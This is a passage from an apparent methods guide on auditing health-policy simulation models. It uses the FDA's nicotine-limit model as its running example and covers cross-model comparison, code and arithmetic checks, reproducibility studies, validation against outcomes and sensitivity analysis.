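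Carroll, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Nicotine Reduction Standard in Cigarettes and Estimated Lives Saved and Deaths Averted*, ran the same model under 24 sets of assumptions and estimated 0.59 to 2.43 million deaths averted and 16.8 to 62.0 million life-years gained. The lowest estimates assume that nobody starts smoking with or without the nicotine limit, so there are few future smokers to save, and that the limit doubles the quit rate. The highest assume that people keep starting at today's rate, and that the limit triples the quit rate immediately and raises it to 80% a year by 2049. Since one model can produce such a wide range, a difference between two models' results can come from their assumptions rather than their design.

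### How to run a comparison

The auditor needs runs designed to find the cause of a gap, because published results usually differ in several ways at once. The steps below start with the checks that take the least effort.

1. Fill in a table of structures with a column for each model. The rows cover who is simulated, the time step, the baseline trend, the diseases, the lag after quitting, the product groups, the discount rate, the start and end years, and the exact definition of each outcome.
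2. Ask each team to rerun its published analysis and report the same outputs for every year, without discounting. These should include the number of smokers, the number of people alive, all deaths, and deaths attributable to tobacco.
3. Give every model the same inputs, meaning the same starting population, rates of starting and quitting, death risks and response to the rule. Any gap that closes came from the inputs. Whatever remains comes from the structure or from an error in the code.
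4. Run the same scenarios in every model, including some with obvious answers. A rule that changes nobody's behaviour must have no effect. If everyone quits on the first day, the results will show how each model handles the lag.
5. Change one feature at a time in one model until it matches the other, and record how far the result moves at each step.

Some models can't take a common input. A model with three groups, for instance, has no parameter for the rate of switching to e-cigarettes. The auditor should record this as a structural difference rather than force the number into the nearest parameter.

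In the last step, the size of each change can depend on the order in which the auditor makes them. Suppose one team models the town with 5% quitting and no relapse, and gets an effect of 36.7. Another uses 8% and lets a tenth of former smokers relapse each year, and gets 11.3. If the auditor changes the quit rate first, the effect drops by 22.9, and adding relapse then lowers it by only 2.4. If the auditor adds relapse first, the effect drops by 6.5, and changing the quit rate then lowers it by 18.8. The total gap is 25.4 in both cases, apart from rounding, but relapse accounts for nearly three times as much of it when it is added first.

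With two features, the auditor can run all four combinations and report the range for each. With ten, there are 1,024 combinations, so it is better to combine only the few features that moved the result most when changed individually.

For the nicotine limit, step 2 would probably explain most of the difference in deaths without changing either model. Steps 3 to 5 would then test whether the match in life-years is real or the result of errors that cancel out.

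### How far to standardise

Singh and colleagues want both model structures and outputs to be more standard, so that governments can compare policies across models and countries, and compare tobacco policies with other ways of preventing disease. There is a good case for this, because a health ministry choosing between a tobacco tax and a screening programme can't rerun a dozen models first. Auditors would also work faster if they knew where to look for the lag or the baseline trend.

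The main objection to a standard structure is that its faults would spread to every model that used it, as faults in shared data do. If every team adopted the same lag and it was too short, all their results would be too optimistic. A standard structure would also suit some questions badly, as the disease criterion was a poor fit for Tobacco Town.

CISNET's shared smoking histories offer a compromise, since models of different design can all use them. Each team should also run its model with its own inputs, to catch faults in the shared data. If the results are close with the shared inputs but far apart with the teams' own, the department should spend its money on better data rather than on another model.

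Standardising outputs and scenarios, however, takes modellers almost no work and hides no errors. A regulator could require every team that submits a model on a rule to report total deaths, attributable deaths and people alive in each year, and to include one run with a baseline that the regulator supplies. Teams could still build the rest as they liked. With such a requirement for the nicotine limit, anyone reading CAsToR's comment could have seen whether 1.7 million and 4.3 million were rival estimates or two ways of counting the same people.

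## Checking the code and the arithmetic

If two models still disagree when an auditor gives them the same inputs, one of them may contain a mistake. Auditors should start with the quickest checks. They can compare a report's text with its tables and recompute a few figures by hand using only the published documents. If they can run the model, they can also test it with extreme values and check that no simulated people appear or disappear by mistake. Rerunning the whole analysis takes more time, and rebuilding the model from its description takes the most.

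### Comparing the text with the tables

The FDA's model document fails the first of these checks in a small way. In the text, the FDA estimates that the nicotine limit would avoid 183,400 deaths from second-hand smoke by 2060 and 427,800 by 2100, but the table on the next page lists 168,300 and 409,100. The text and table also differ on perinatal deaths (those from smoking in pregnancy, including sudden infant death) and deaths in fires started by smoking.

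| Deaths avoided | In the text | In the table | Total implied by the text | Total implied by the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-hand smoke, by 2060 | 183,400 | 168,300 | 1.94 million | 1.78 million |
| Second-hand smoke, by 2100 | 427,800 | 409,100 | 4.53 million | 4.33 million |
| Perinatal, by 2060 | 4,500 | 4,100 | 1.94 million | 1.77 million |
| Perinatal, by 2100 | 10,500 | 10,000 | 4.53 million | 4.32 million |
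| Fires, by 2060 | 2,600 | 2,400 | 1.93 million | 1.78 million |
| Fires, by 2100 | 6,100 | 5,800 | 4.52 million | 4.30 million |

Dividing each published figure by the agency's ratio of past deaths gives the total that the agency must have used, shown in the last two columns. For second-hand smoke, the ratio is 41,280 deaths a year to 437,400 among smokers, or 9.4%. Multiplying the 1.8 million for 2060 by 9.4% gives about 169,000, which fits the table. Only the table's figures give the headline totals of 1.8 million and 4.3 million when divided by their ratios.

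Calculating from the original death counts is safer than using the printed percentages. The FDA rounds the perinatal ratio to 0.2%, which would give 3,600 deaths by 2060 and match neither figure. The unrounded ratio, 1,013 ÷ 437,400, gives about 4,200.

The three text figures for 2060 are all 8% to 10% too high, and those for 2100 are about 5% too high, so the ratios are probably right and the agency multiplied them by a different total. The text may contain figures left over from an earlier run of the model. After outside experts reviewed a draft, the FDA (2023) adopted newer estimates of how many smokers switch products, which would have required a new run. More switching in the baseline scenario lowers the number of deaths avoided, so if the newer rates were higher, the total would have fallen, which fits text figures that are too high. Another sign of mixed versions is that the agency's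 September 2023 replies to the reviewers quote a sentence it says it added just before the table of main results, but the November document has no such sentence there. This evidence doesn't prove that an earlier run is the cause. The four reviewers did not mention the mismatch, but the numbers may have agreed in the draft they read.

The mistake doesn't affect the headline results, because the agency calculates the smaller figures from the headline total. The FDA also used 1.8 million and 4.3 million when it announced the proposed rule. The mistake probably didn't affect the dollar figures either. The economists value the deaths avoided among users at $18.7 trillion and those from second-hand smoke at $1.8 trillion. 9.4% of $18.7 trillion is $1.76 trillion, which rounds to the second figure. If the second-hand smoke figure were 9% too high, it would be about $1.9 trillion.

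The impact analysis also contains errors. For 2025, the FDA economists list $10,173 million in federal tobacco taxes, $29,976 million in state taxes and a total of $31,149 million, but the two parts add up to $40,149 million. The state taxes on each product in the earlier tables add up to $20,975 million, so someone probably typed a 9 instead of a 0. The cigarette table for 2030 lists federal tax as $6,243 million, but 6,528 million packs at $1.01 each make $6,593 million. Both yearly totals are correct, which suggests that someone made the mistakes while copying numbers into the tables.

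### When a hand check gives a false alarm

A mismatch can also be the checker's mistake. One of the FDA's reviewers added up the yearly rates at which people aged 9 to 30 start smoking and concluded that about 19% of each generation would take it up. That seemed too high, because only 7.8% of 18–24-year-olds smoked in 2018. The FDA replied that the reviewer had added the figure for females (10.62%) to the figure for males (8.33%). Their average, about 9.5%, is plausible. The query still led the agency to recheck the rates and clarify the table's caption. In its reply, the FDA also gave peak yearly rates of 2.7% for girls and 4.1% for boys, which is odd if females have the higher total, so an auditor could ask whether someone swapped the labels.

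The cigar estimates could cause another false alarm. The FDA attributes 7,397 deaths a year to the cigars that the rule covers, or 1.7% of the deaths from cigarettes. Applying that ratio to the 1.8 million deaths avoided by 2060 gives about 30,000 for cigars, but the agency reports 54,800. In the final document, the agency assumes that cigar deaths stay constant until 2065 while cigarette deaths fall, so it uses a different ratio for each year. Checking the result therefore requires the yearly figures.

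Some correct results look like bugs. The FDA projects 19.8 million additional quitters within four years of the limit, but only 19.5 million within five. The cumulative total can fall because it is the difference between two scenarios. By the fifth year, most smokers have already quit under the limit, while people in the baseline scenario go on quitting. The gap between the two scenarios in the town model closes after year 13 for a similar reason.

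### Extreme values and missing people

For some inputs, anyone can work out the right answer without a computer. If nobody in the town quits, there should still be 200 smokers after five years. If everybody quits, there should be none from the end of year one onward. The faulty town program, which subtracts a share of the original 200 every year, passes the first test and gets year one of the second right, but in year two it subtracts another 200 and gives minus 200 smokers. At the normal 5% rate, the program would not show a negative number until year 21, so a five-year run would not reveal the problem.

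The population at the end of each year should also equal the population at the start, plus births and net migration, minus deaths. Moving someone from one group to another should not change the total. Suppose a programmer adds relapse to the town model and adds the relapsing smokers to current smokers, but forgets to subtract them from former smokers. After five years, the baseline scenario has 163.8 smokers instead of 162.9, and the rule's estimated effect is 29.3 instead of 30.1. Few readers would question either number, but checking the total would catch the error, because the town now has 209.5 people although nobody has moved in or been born.

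This check is especially important for the nicotine model, because it calculates life-years gained as the difference between two population counts. If the program lost people in only one scenario, the life-years gained would include that error.

A mistake of this kind affected school funding in England in 2023. In July, the Department for Education published the funding rates schools would receive for 2024–25. It withdrew them in October because officials had made an error in processing the forecast pupil numbers. With the correct numbers, the published rates would have cost about £370 million (0.62%) more than the £59.6 billion budget. The department kept the budget and lowered the rates, so the average rise per pupil fell from 2.7% to 1.9%. The government then asked Peter Wyman, an accountant from outside the department, to lead a review of how officials checked the calculation.

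The error had roughly the same effect as leaving out one pupil in 160. Nobody would notice that by looking at a spreadsheet, and the formula could have been correct. Comparing the number of pupils in the calculation with the number in the original forecast would probably have shown the gap in minutes.

### Rerunning the code

A rerun tests whether the code and inputs produce the published numbers. According to the FDA's *Population Health Model Code and Inputs*, a set of instructions for programmers, all 7,000 runs of the nicotine model take about 175 minutes on a laptop. The user needs MATLAB, which is commercial software. The program saves the medians and prediction ranges in a spreadsheet, along with a comparison of its population and death totals with US Census projections.

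An auditor would still have to allow for possible small differences between runs, because the instructions do not mention a random seed. The seven specialists' estimates are in the program and not in the input spreadsheet, so the auditor would have to compare them with the published estimates separately. The listed outputs don't include deaths from second-hand smoke, perinatal causes or fires, which the agency works out afterwards. A successful rerun would therefore confirm the 1.8 million but would not reveal the mismatch in the text.

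The auditor should decide in advance how close a rerun has to come. It is better to set this tolerance for the estimated effect, which is the figure officials use, than for each scenario. In the town, a 2% error is 3.1 smokers in the baseline scenario and 2.4 in the policy scenario. If the errors go in opposite directions, the estimated effect of 36.7 is off by 5.5, or 15%.

### How often a rerun works

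Heather, Monks and colleagues (2025), in *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research*, tried to reproduce eight published models with public Python or R code, on subjects such as intensive care and disease screening. The team chose which tables, figures and numbers to reproduce from each article and allowed up to 40 hours per model, not counting computer time. The researcher could repair code, write missing parts and ask the original authors for help. At least two team members had to agree on whether each result matched.

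They reproduced four models in full, two of them in under four hours and two in 12 to 15 hours. The other four took 18 to 28 hours and gave only some of the published results. Across all eight models, 49 of the 63 results matched.

The team also scored each article against two reporting checklists, STRESS-DES (the version of STRESS for discrete event models) and a general checklist for health models.

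| Results reproduced | STRESS-DES items met | General checklist items met |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 68% | 71% |
| 9 of 9 | 71% | 75% |
| 5 of 5 | 92% | 76% |
| 1 of 1 | 67% | 53% |
| 16 of 17 | 71% | 73% |
| 4 of 5 | 84% | 88% |
| 3 of 8 | 61% | 44% |
| 1 of 8 | 78% | 59% |

Scores on the STRESS-DES checklist did not predict whether a model could be reproduced in full. The average was 74.5% for the four models the team fully reproduced and 73.5% for the others. Eight models are too few to rule out a weak link, but the obstacles the team met help explain the result. In half of the models, the parameters in the code differed from those in the article. An article can meet a checklist by listing its parameters even if the code uses other values. Six of the seven models with several scenarios did not include the code for every scenario, and only one of the eight models came with the code for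 every published result.

Auditors should probably expect a lower success rate elsewhere. An earlier review that Heather and colleagues cite found that only 8.3% of 564 papers on such models shared their code, and authors who share code may be more careful. One researcher did all the reproductions, and another might have succeeded with different models. The causes of failure are more useful than the exact rate, because most of them are easy to prevent. Modellers have already run every scenario and drawn every chart, so they only need to publish the files.

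### CovidSim

In March 2020 Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London used a simulation called CovidSim to project about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody acted to slow the spread of Covid-19. The projection became part of the argument over lockdown, but outsiders couldn't see the code. Ferguson said he had written its thousands of undocumented lines more than 13 years earlier to model influenza. That spring the team published a version that professional software engineers had helped tidy.

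Programmers who reviewed the program criticised it harshly. One of their main complaints was that it could give different results from the same settings and the same random seed. The modellers answered that the simulation was random by design and that they averaged many runs. Averaging deals with the randomness in the results, but a program that can't reproduce its own results is hard to test, because nobody can tell whether a change in the output comes from a new bug or from chance.

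Stephen Eglen, a computational scientist at the University of Cambridge, then reran the analysis with the public code and reported in June 2020 that he had reproduced the main results, with small differences in the numbers. This countered the claim that the bugs had produced the projection. The untidy code justified demanding such a rerun, but not rejecting the results without one. The rerun could not show whether the model's assumptions about infection and behaviour were right, because it used the same assumptions.

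### Rebuilding the model independently

A rerun also repeats any mistake in the program. Someone who reruns the faulty town program will get 50 fewer smokers again, while someone who writes a new program from the specification will get 36.7. The second programmer should not look at the first program, because it is easy to copy a misreading of the specification along with the code.

If the two versions disagree, the description may be at fault. A rebuild of the town model with relapse, for example, could have shown that the description lacked a rule for people who quit and relapse in the same year, even if both programs were sound.

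Rebuilding the whole nicotine model would be a large job. It has nine use states for each sex and year of age, or about 1,800 groups if ages run to 100, and it also tracks how long ago people quit. An auditor could start by modeling only cigarettes and checking whether adult smoking in the baseline scenario falls from 12.5% in 2021 to 5.3% in 2050, as the FDA projects. None of the 25 tobacco models that Huang and colleagues reviewed came with code, so outsiders could not try to rerun them.

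### Models with closed code or confidential data

Some owners will not release their code because they sell the model, and some data are confidential because they describe patients or firms. An author's promise to share code on request is unreliable. In one study that Heather and colleagues cite, researchers wrote to modellers who had made that promise and heard back from fewer than 1%.

An auditor who can't read the code may still be able to test it by choosing the inputs and examining the outputs, which is called black-box testing. Useful tests compare runs whose outputs should be related in a known way, so the auditor doesn't need to know the correct output of any single run. The table shows four such tests on the faulty town program.

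| Test | What a sound model gives | What the faulty program gives |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same quit rate in both scenarios | No effect | No effect |
| Raise the quit rate | Fewer smokers | Fewer smokers |
| Start with 400 smokers instead of 200 | Twice the effect | Twice the effect (100 instead of 50) |
| Run the baseline for five years, then restart from the result for five more | The same as a ten-year run (119.7 smokers) | 112.5 smokers, against 100 in a ten-year run |

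The faulty program passes three of the four tests, so a few passes are weak evidence that a closed model is sound. The restart test catches the error because the program depends on the number of smokers at the start of the run, which the specification does not allow. To find such errors, an auditor needs a specification detailed enough to show what to test.

Before testing, the auditor should ask the owner to reproduce the published result through the same access the auditor will use, and should record the version number. Otherwise the owner could provide a newer version that no longer has the errors.

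If only the data are confidential, the owner can release the code with made-up data in the same format, so that outsiders can find errors in the program. To have the real data checked as well, the owner could give one reviewer access under a confidentiality agreement, or run checks written by the auditor and return only totals. The auditor can then compare the totals with published statistics, as officials could have done with the English pupil numbers.

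These checks are impossible if the owner refuses to let anyone else run the model. A department that buys a closed model should therefore include the right to test it in the contract, because the owner has little reason to agree once it has been paid.

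## Comparing projections with what happened

A program can match its specification and still give a wrong projection, because its assumptions about people may be wrong. The only way to find out is to compare the projection with what actually happens. That can take decades for a tobacco rule, and the comparison is often a weaker test than it seems.

### Four kinds of validation

Modellers use "validation" for four checks of very different strength. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and applies each to the faulty town program, which projects 150 smokers after five years without the rule when it should project 154.8.

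| Kind | What someone compares the model with | What it can reveal | Does it catch the faulty program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Experts' sense of what is plausible | Absurd results | No, because 150 looks reasonable |
| Internal | The model's own specification | Errors in the calculation | Yes |
| Cross | Other models of the same problem | One team's unusual choices | Only if the other teams wrote their own code |
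| External | Observations that were not inputs | Wrong assumptions, as well as errors | Probably not, because chance alone moves the real count by about six either way |

Internal validation usually means verification, though some modellers use the term for comparing a model with the data used to build it. External validation ranks highest because it is the only check that can show the 5% quit rate is wrong, but it doesn't replace the others, as the last row shows.

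Of the 25 tobacco models that Huang and colleagues reviewed, eight had external validation, and two of those also had cross-validation. One had only internal validation. The review lists four more as validated but doesn't name a method. For the other 12, the team found no check beyond journal peer review, which it treated as face validation.

### Tracking the trend and knowing the effect

Suppose the town adopts its rule and counts 118 smokers five years later. Both teams projected 118.1, although one assumed that 5% of smokers would quit each year without the rule and the other assumed 8%. The first team estimates that the rule reduced the number of smokers by 36.7, and the second estimates 13.7. The count can't be used to tell which estimate is right, because nobody can observe the baseline once a rule is in force.

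In *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model of smokeless tobacco*, the modellers checked whether projected tobacco use fell within the 95% confidence intervals of surveys from 2002, 2010–11 and 2014–15. They then ran the model again with every policy frozen at its 1993 level, and took the difference between the runs as the effect of the policies. The surveys test only the first run, so a model that overstates the policies' effect and understates the decline that would have happened anyway could match them just as well.

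The result of the first test can also depend on the choice of survey. *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model* compares the model's figure for smoking among men in 2010, 17.9%, with two national surveys, which found 17.2% and 21.5%. The model's 28.8% decline since 1998 is close to the first survey's 29.6% but far from the second's 18.6%, so reporting only the first survey would make the model look very accurate.

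Calibrating a model, or adjusting it until its output fits some data, can weaken the test further. *The Brazil SimSmoke Policy Simulation Model* used the same two household surveys as the main data for both calibration and validation. If the modellers adjusted the model to fit a survey, its later agreement with that survey is not external validation.

### What the FDA's comparisons test

The FDA compared its nicotine model with several sets of figures and found them similar. Its projection of the total US population stays within about 1% of the Census Bureau's up to 2060. This is weak evidence, because the model takes its starting population, births and migration from the Census Bureau, and because the Census figures for future years are also projections. Deaths are a better test, and the model's projection of them starts below the Census Bureau's and comes within 1% of it only by 2060.

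The comparisons with past smoking use the 2015 version of the model and estimates from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Measure | Model | CDC |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking at ages 18–44, 2000 to 2010 | 27.0% to 22.7% | 26.7% to 21.5% |
| Smoking at ages 45–64, 2000 to 2010 | 24.0% to 18.9% | 23.7% to 21.1% |
| Smoking deaths a year, 2000–2004 to 2005–2009 | 416,000 to 390,000 | 392,000 to 438,000 |

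These figures are comparable for adults as a whole, as the FDA says, but in the model smoking among people aged 45 to 64 falls about twice as fast as it actually did. This error is partly offset because younger adults quit too slowly in the model. It still matters for projecting deaths, because people in late middle age account for many of the smoking deaths of the next two decades. Smoking deaths fall in the model but rise in the CDC's figures. The FDA points out that the CDC counts deaths from a set list of diseases, while the model uses deaths from all causes. The CDC's two figures also come from different reports, so a change of method might explain some of the rise.

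An outside reviewer noticed that the draft showed an old version of the model and survey data only up to 2012, and asked to see the current version against newer data. The FDA added a chart with newer data, covering 2015 to 2022, but the projection in it comes from the 2018 paper, not the current version. The chart is still useful because the surveys for the last few years took place after the paper came out, so the projection for those years was a real forecast. The current version starts in 2021, so in 2023 the agency had little survey data to compare with it. An auditor now has several more years of results to use.

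All of these comparisons concern the baseline. No country has limited nicotine in this way, so the agency had no observed effect to compare with the specialists' estimates. An audit should therefore report that the FDA has partly tested the baseline and that the limit's effect on the population is untested.

### When the assumptions did not come true

The FDA assumed that the nicotine limit would start in 2027. If it starts later or never, nobody will be able to compare the policy scenario directly with events. The economists' main baseline already can't be compared this way, because it includes a menthol rule that the government withdrew. Projections like these are conditional, and if a condition fails, neither a gap nor a close match between the projection and events shows whether the model is good.

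From 2021 the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub combined several teams' projections of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) examines the 14 rounds that the hub published up to November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected between 12 and 52 weeks ahead under four scenarios. From the second round on, the scenarios formed a two-by-two grid, such as high or low vaccine uptake combined with a more or less transmissible variant. The organisers generally tried to choose the high and low values so that the true values would fall between them.

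The team first checked the assumptions alone. It had data to check 19 of them, and for 14 of those the truth fell between the two assumed values for most of the projection period. The team then excluded every week after an unforeseen variant had become dominant, which happened in seven of the 14 rounds, after 22 weeks on average. From the remaining weeks it kept only the scenario closest to events, or two scenarios where it could not choose between them. It judged the models on the 31% of the original projections that remained.

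A 95% range should contain the true figure 95% of the time. The hub's combined ranges contained 79% of the weekly case counts, and the typical single team's contained 40%. The results for hospital admissions and deaths were almost the same. So even when the assumptions were roughly right, the ranges from single models were far too narrow. The FDA's ranges for the nicotine limit also come from a single model, though one of a very different kind.

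Coverage alone would reward a team for giving uselessly wide ranges, so the evaluation also used a score that penalises width. For a range from *l* to *u* meant to contain the truth with probability 1 − α, the score is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the truth falls outside the range)

and a lower score is better. Suppose one team gives a 95% range of 110 to 126 smokers for the town and another gives 100 to 140. If the count is 118, they score 16 and 40, and the narrower range wins. If the count is 130, the first team scores 16 + 40 × 4 = 176 and the second still scores 40. The full measure averages such scores over 11 ranges and the error of the median.

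On this measure, the combined projections were 39% to 58% better, depending on the outcome, than assuming current levels would continue. They did worse than forecasts made four weeks ahead, which used newer data for most weeks. They correctly identified only 24% of the periods when the numbers were rising.

Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the plausible weeks with hindsight is a weakness of their method. Many of them also worked on the hub. In 43% of comparisons, the scenario closest to the facts did not produce the best projection, so some projections were right for the wrong reasons. They did not test the difference between scenarios with and without an intervention, which is the figure an impact assessment needs.

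They also suggest rerunning the old model with corrected assumptions, which would suit a rule better. An auditor of the nicotine model could enter the true start date, leave out the menthol rule, change nothing else, and compare the result with the surveys. Any remaining error comes from the rest of the model.

### Plain cigarette packs in the UK

In May 2016 the UK began to require plain packaging for cigarettes and rolling tobacco, with a year for shops to sell old stock. Only Australia had a similar rule at the time, so the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) relied partly on experts' estimates of the effect, as the FDA did. The table compares DHSC's original figures with those in its *Post-Implementation Review of Tobacco Legislation* (2022). The figures for business costs come from *The Standardised Packaging of Tobacco Products Regulations 2015* (2021), an opinion on that review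 by the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC).

| Quantity | Before the rule | In the review | Source of the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 11–15 in England who had ever smoked | 21.0% in 2015 | 18.3% in 2014 | Survey |
| Extra adults quitting, in each of 2016 and 2017 | 200,000 | 170,000 | Recalculation |
| Fewer 15-year-old regular smokers, each year after 2016 | 5,500 | 5,209 | Recalculation |
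| Yearly cost to business | £36.8 million | £32 million | Recalculation |

Only the first row compares a projection with an observation. It shows that the baseline was wrong, because youth smoking was already well below the projected level before the rule existed. For the other rows, DHSC put the lower smoking figures into the original calculation and kept the assumed effect of the packs, so the 170,000 extra quitters are an estimate rather than a count. An auditor might also ask why the effect on 15-year-olds fell by only 5% when the starting figure was 13% lower than projected. The reason may be that the calculation allows for other tobacco rules.

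On whether the packs worked, DHSC cites a study of monthly surveys of almost 280,000 people over 13 years. It found that the odds of being a smoker dropped when the transition ended in May 2017, and that the downward trend stayed the same afterwards. This is fairly good evidence, but another set of tobacco regulations came in during the same period, and the department accepts that the indicators probably reflect both sets.

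Its yearly figures are less persuasive. Adult smoking fell from 17.2% in 2015 to 14.7% in 2018. The average yearly fall, as a proportion of the previous year's figure, rose from about 4% in the four years before the rule to 4.8% in the four years after, but only because of an 8.1% fall in 2016. Without that year, the later average is 3.7%. Few plain packs were on sale in 2016, and six months into the transition only 11.7% of students in one survey had seen one.

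The tobacco companies also projected that without branding, smokers would switch to the cheapest packs and prices would fall. Instead, the average price of 20 cigarettes rose from just under £9 in 2015 to over £11 in 2020, though tobacco tax also affects the price.

The RPC judged the review fit for purpose, but said that DHSC should have revisited its other assumptions, explained throughout what it was comparing the results with, and planned how to monitor long-term effects. Long-term monitoring matters most for checking a health model because, as DHSC says, five years is too short to see a change in lung cancer.

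### How often the UK looks back

The law required DHSC to review the plain packs rule. Under the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015, regulations that affect business must either contain a review clause or come with a statement of why one is not appropriate (RPC, 2025). The first post-implementation review is normally due within five years, and then another every five years. DHSC published its review of plain packs almost six years after the rule took effect.

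Such delays are common. In 2021 departments finished only 40% of reviews on time, according to RPC (2025). In April 2025, 85 reviews were overdue, and over 40% of them belonged to the Department for Transport, according to RPC's *Update on progress against Departments' evaluation commitments* (2025). The backlog fell to 47 by December 2025 and was still 47 in May 2026, because new reviews became overdue while departments cleared old ones. The Ministry of Justice and the Health and Safety Executive had cleared their backlogs by May, according to RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026). The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero had missed two of its own deadlines and still had five reviews outstanding.

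A backlog can shrink without anyone doing a review. One case left the list because new legislation had come in. RPC's *From review to reform* (2026) describes many finished reviews that made a well-supported case for amending a regulation but led to no action.

### Recording in advance what would show the model wrong

A reviewer five years later can only check what the original team wrote down. The steps below take little time while the model is still in use but are hard to do afterwards.

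1. Save the exact version of the model and its inputs, with the projected figures for every year in both scenarios.
2. Choose a few quantities that will change early and that someone already measures. For a tobacco rule, the quit rate is more useful than deaths in 2060. Name the survey and the definition, because two surveys can disagree by four percentage points.
3. Work out when the difference will be large enough to see. In the town, chance alone would put the number of smokers after one year between 172 and 188 with the rule and between 184 and 196 without it, so a count of 186 would settle nothing. After three years the ranges are 133 to 158 and 162 to 181, which no longer overlap.
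4. Find a comparison that can stand in for the baseline, such as a similar town without the rule, and start collecting data there before the rule begins. If the neighbour falls from 200 smokers to 155 in five years while the town falls to 118, the 5% team was about right. If the neighbour falls to 132, the 8% team was.
5. List the conditions, such as the start date, taxes and other rules, and commit to rerunning the saved model with the true values if any of them changes.
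6. For each quantity, write down which result would count against the model and which assumption it would discredit.
7. Name the team responsible, the date of the check and what will happen if the model fails it. The RPC asks for an owner, an action plan, a timetable and a way to track progress whenever a review recommends change, and the same list would work here.

The sixth step would have shown that the FDA's projections are hard to test early. The prediction range for adult smoking in 2027 includes almost any result short of no effect at all, so a survey in the first year could hardly prove the model wrong. The range for 2050, 0.1% to 2.7% compared with a baseline of 5.3%, is much easier to contradict, but that test is decades away.

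The FDA could fix this by publishing the results for each of the seven specialists separately, since two of them expected far less quitting than the others. If the limit ever takes effect, the first good survey would give some idea of whose estimates were closer, and the agency could rerun the projections for later decades with more weight on those estimates.

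## Testing how far the answer depends on assumptions

The nicotine limit is still a proposal, so nobody can yet compare its projected effect with actual outcomes. But an auditor can use sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and running the model again, to find out which assumptions the projection depends on most. The methods differ in how many inputs they change at once, and the simplest one can miss the largest errors.

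### Changing one input at a time

In a one-at-a-time analysis, the modeller changes one input, keeps the others at their usual values and records how much the result changes. The earlier test of the town's survey error was an example, using baseline quit rates of 3.6% and 6.4% in place of 5%.

The method fails when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose the council wants to know how many of the 200 smokers would give up tobacco altogether in the rule's first year. That number is 200 times the share who stop smoking, times the share of those quitters who don't switch to another product such as e-cigarettes. Suppose the first share could be 10% or 50%, the second could be 25% or 75%, and all four combinations are equally likely.

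| | 25% of quitters avoid other products | 75% of quitters avoid other products |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of smokers quit | 5 people | 15 people |
| 50% of smokers quit | 25 people | 75 people |

An analyst who starts from 5 people and raises only the first share gets 25, an increase of 20. Raising only the second share gives 15, an increase of 10. Adding both increases to the original 5 gives 35, but the correct figure when both shares are high is 75. The missing 40 come from an interaction between the shares, which appears only when both change.

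Changing one input at a time covers less of the range of possible assumptions as a model gains inputs. If each input is a line from its lowest to its highest value, two inputs make a square and ten make a ten-dimensional box. An analyst who starts at the centre and works this way never leaves the ball that just fits inside. In two dimensions the ball is a circle covering 79% of the square, but in ten it fills 0.25% of the box. The rest is the corners, where several assumptions are wrong at once. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, compare the practice with testing a scaffold by shaking one of its stairs at a time.

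*Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) reports that the vast majority of nutrition and public health evaluations that include a sensitivity analysis still change one input at a time.

### Changing all the inputs together

In a probabilistic sensitivity analysis, the modeller gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, draws a value for every input at once, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is. The table above is a small example with four runs, which have an average of 30 people and a variance (the average squared distance from 30) of 725.

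The spread alone doesn't show which input causes it. Global sensitivity analysis divides it up, often with the first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

*S* = Var(E[*Y*|*X*]) / Var(*Y*)

Here *Y* is the result and *X* is one input. E[*Y*|*X*] is the average result when *X* is fixed and the other inputs vary. The index is the share of the variance of *Y* that would disappear, on average, if we knew the true value of *X*.

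With 10% of smokers quitting, the average result is (5 + 15) / 2 = 10, and with 50% it is 50. The variance of 10 and 50 is 400 and the total variance is 725, so the index for quitting is 400 / 725, or 55%. For the share who avoid other products, the two averages are 15 and 45, their variance is 225, and the index is 31%. The remaining 14% comes from the interaction between the two assumptions. If the council can pay for only one survey, it should ask smokers whether they would quit.

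An input with a low first-order index can still affect the result through interactions with other inputs, so analysts also calculate a total index that includes those interactions. In the example, the total index is 69% for quitting and 45% for avoiding other products.

Real inputs can take any value in a range, so nobody can list every combination. A standard method estimates the indices from *N* × (*k* + 2) runs, where *k* is the number of inputs and *N* is often about 1,000. With *N* at 1,000, ten inputs require 12,000 runs, which would take about five hours on a laptop at the nicotine program's speed. Computing time is therefore not a good reason to skip the analysis.

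The indices depend on the ranges the modeller chooses. If the council assumed that 45% to 55% of quitters would avoid other products, that input's index would drop from 31% to 2%, although nothing about the town had changed. A range that is too narrow makes an input seem to matter less than it does. Saltelli and colleagues give the example of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada, where the safety model assumed that water would seep down at most 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found, at the depth of the store, a chlorine isotope from atomic bomb tests, which implied a speed of about 3,000 millimetres a year. Sampling within the assumed range could not have revealed this faster flow.

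### How the FDA questioned its specialists

For the nicotine limit, the most important ranges came from expert elicitation, a formal procedure for getting numerical estimates and their uncertainty from specialists. In 2015 the FDA's contractor, Industrial Economics, searched the literature for researchers in tobacco science and policy. It ranked them by h-index (an h-index of 40 means 40 papers cited at least 40 times each) and worked down the list until it had recruited eight. Each had to certify that they had no conflict of interest. This is a transparent way to choose a panel, but citation counts don't measure forecasting skill. One of the eight had retired by the 2018 round, and two of the seven who returned worked in the same department at New York University.

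An interviewer questioned each specialist separately by web conference on five subjects:

- the share of smokers who would quit
- the share of quitters who would switch to a product outside the limit
- the share of remaining smokers who would also use such a product
- the fall in the rate at which people start smoking
- the share of people deterred from smoking who would start on another product instead

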